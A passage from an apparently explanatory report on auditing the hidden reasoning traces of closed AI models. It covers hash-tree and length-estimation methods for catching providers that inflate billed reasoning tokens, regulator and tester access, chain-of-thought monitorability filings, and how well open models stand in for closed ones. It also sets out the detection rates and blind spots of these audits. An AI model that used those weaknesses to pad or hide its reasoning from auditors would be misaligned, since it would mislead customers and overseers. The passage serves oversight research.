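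The hash tree prevents the provider from claiming tokens for which it has no fingerprints, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote them. The provider builds the tree and could fill it with padding, which the relevance test has to catch. Sun and colleagues tested it on traces from DeepSeek-R1 to which they had added fabricated tokens. With three fabricated tokens for every real one, the better version of the test caught up to 94.7% of the inflated traces. It caught about 84% when the padding reused words from the same prompt, trace or answer, and 40.1% when fabricated tokens made up only 10% of the trace.

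A 40% chance of detection may still deter a provider that cheats routinely, since ten independent audits would raise at least one flag more than 99% of the time. But honest traces sometimes fail too. One network compares blocks with answers, and it wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks. Sun and colleagues gave another language model blocks that this network had misjudged, and it also rejected 36.7% of the genuine ones. These rejections are unsurprising because reasoning models often pursue an idea that contributes nothing to the answer. An auditor would therefore need to know how often an honest provider fails before drawing conclusions from a few flags.

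CoIn also requires a lot from the provider, which has to compute the fingerprints, build the trees and answer the auditor's requests. An audit of an honest trace exposes the embeddings of 38% to 49% of its blocks on average, depending on block size. A language model could use these embeddings and the sampled tokens to reconstruct much of the blocks' meaning but little of their wording, so a company worried about distillation might still object. The method also cannot detect a provider that makes its model think longer than necessary, since the extra tokens would be real and relevant.

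### Estimating the length of a trace from the answer

Wang and Sun, who worked on both methods, later argued that cryptographic checks offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to expose. Their alternative, PALACE, predicts how long the hidden trace should have been:

1. The provider releases a sample of prompts with their full traces and answers, guaranteed to come from its own models.
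2. The auditor trains a small language model to estimate the length of a trace from the prompt and the answer.
3. The auditor then improves the estimates for each subject with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1. For a true length y and an estimate ŷ, the reward is max(0, 1 − |ŷ − y| / y). If the true length is 2,624 and the model estimates 2,000, it earns 0.76.
4. When a customer submits a prompt and an answer, a classifier identifies the subject and the matching version of the model makes an estimate.
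5. The auditor compares the estimate with the billed count and flags large differences, both for single answers and for totals over many answers.

Wang and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. With Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, PALACE's estimates were correct for 87–88% of general questions, 62–64% of mathematics problems and 58–60% of programming and medical questions. A simple network given only the lengths of the prompt and the answer did much worse, with 27% correct in mathematics.

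The estimates are still too rough to check a single bill. If an auditor used the same 33% limit to flag bills, more than a third of accurate bills for mathematics problems would exceed it. Yet even with a perfect estimate for the o4-mini call, the provider could bill for nearly 3,500 reasoning tokens instead of 2,624 without being flagged.

Totals are more promising because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The two Qwen versions' totals for each test set were off by 5–8%, except on medical questions, where they were off by 14–17%. Oddly, the simple network did better, with errors of 1–2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had memorised the typical lengths in each set. It would probably do worse for a customer whose questions were unlike those in the provider's sample.

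PALACE requires less of the provider than CoIn does, since the provider only has to release one sample of data and doesn't have to cooperate during an audit. But if the provider padded the traces in that sample, or chose unusually long ones, the auditor's model would learn to accept inflated bills. A new model that reasons more briefly, as GPT-6 Astra does, would require a new sample. The researchers tested the method only on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model distilled from it, so its accuracy on commercial models is unknown.

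Neither method helps with the scientific questions. An auditor could confirm that a model had written 2,624 relevant tokens and still not know whether the reasoning was correct, whether the answer depended on it, or which stage of training had produced it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* also discusses trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that can certify which program ran inside them. Such a certificate could tie a bill to an actual run of a particular model, but it would not show how the model had reasoned.

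### Access for testers and regulators

A company can give testers more than it gives customers without making anything public. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests leading AI systems before and after their release, and it based its December 2026 warning about monitoring on pre-release tests. But early access to a model does not necessarily include its raw traces, its base model or a version without reasoning training. Testers who get the ordinary service a few weeks early see no more than a customer does. Their reports would be much easier to interpret if they always listed which of these the company had supplied.

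Outside groups can also assess a company's own research, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's investigation of accidentally graded traces. A review like this is a useful check on the company's reasoning, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis, so they have to trust both the company and the reviewer.

The EU is starting to require some disclosure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* asks developers to report on monitorability, and Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns this request into a filing to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models. The filing will help outside researchers only if the Office or the company releases it.

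Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to go beyond what companies choose to file by demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. These measures might eventually provide some of the information that closed services withhold. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is necessary but not enough, because companies still decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

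The hint experiments support this argument, because DeepSeek-R1's score almost doubled between two tests that used different hints and judges. If a company reported a single such score, the AI Office would learn little from it without knowing how the company had chosen the hints and the judge.

### How far open models can stand in for closed ones

Without better access to commercial models, researchers have to study open-weight models and ask whether the results carry over. Open models are good evidence of what reasoning training can do. For example, the R1-Zero run showed that rewarding correct answers and proper formatting can greatly raise a base model's accuracy, and that finding holds however commercial models behave. Open models are much weaker evidence of how often a behavior occurs, or how large an effect is, in commercial models.

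Results don't always carry over from one open model family to another. Random rewards, for example, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama or OLMo models. Closed models differ from all of these in size, data and training, and possibly in architecture if the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right. Effects can also change with size, as in the Countdown experiments, where the larger model had less difficulty planning ahead. An effect that shrinks across the sizes researchers can test may be gone in a much larger model.

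Researchers can partly check whether an open model is a fair substitute for a closed one by using tests that need only the models' answers. Koplow and colleagues tested both kinds, and without tools the open and commercial models failed in much the same way on long calculations. This similarity makes it more plausible that the causes found inside the open model also apply to the closed ones. But two models can fail alike for different reasons, and only someone with access to the closed model's internals could tell whether the causes are the same.
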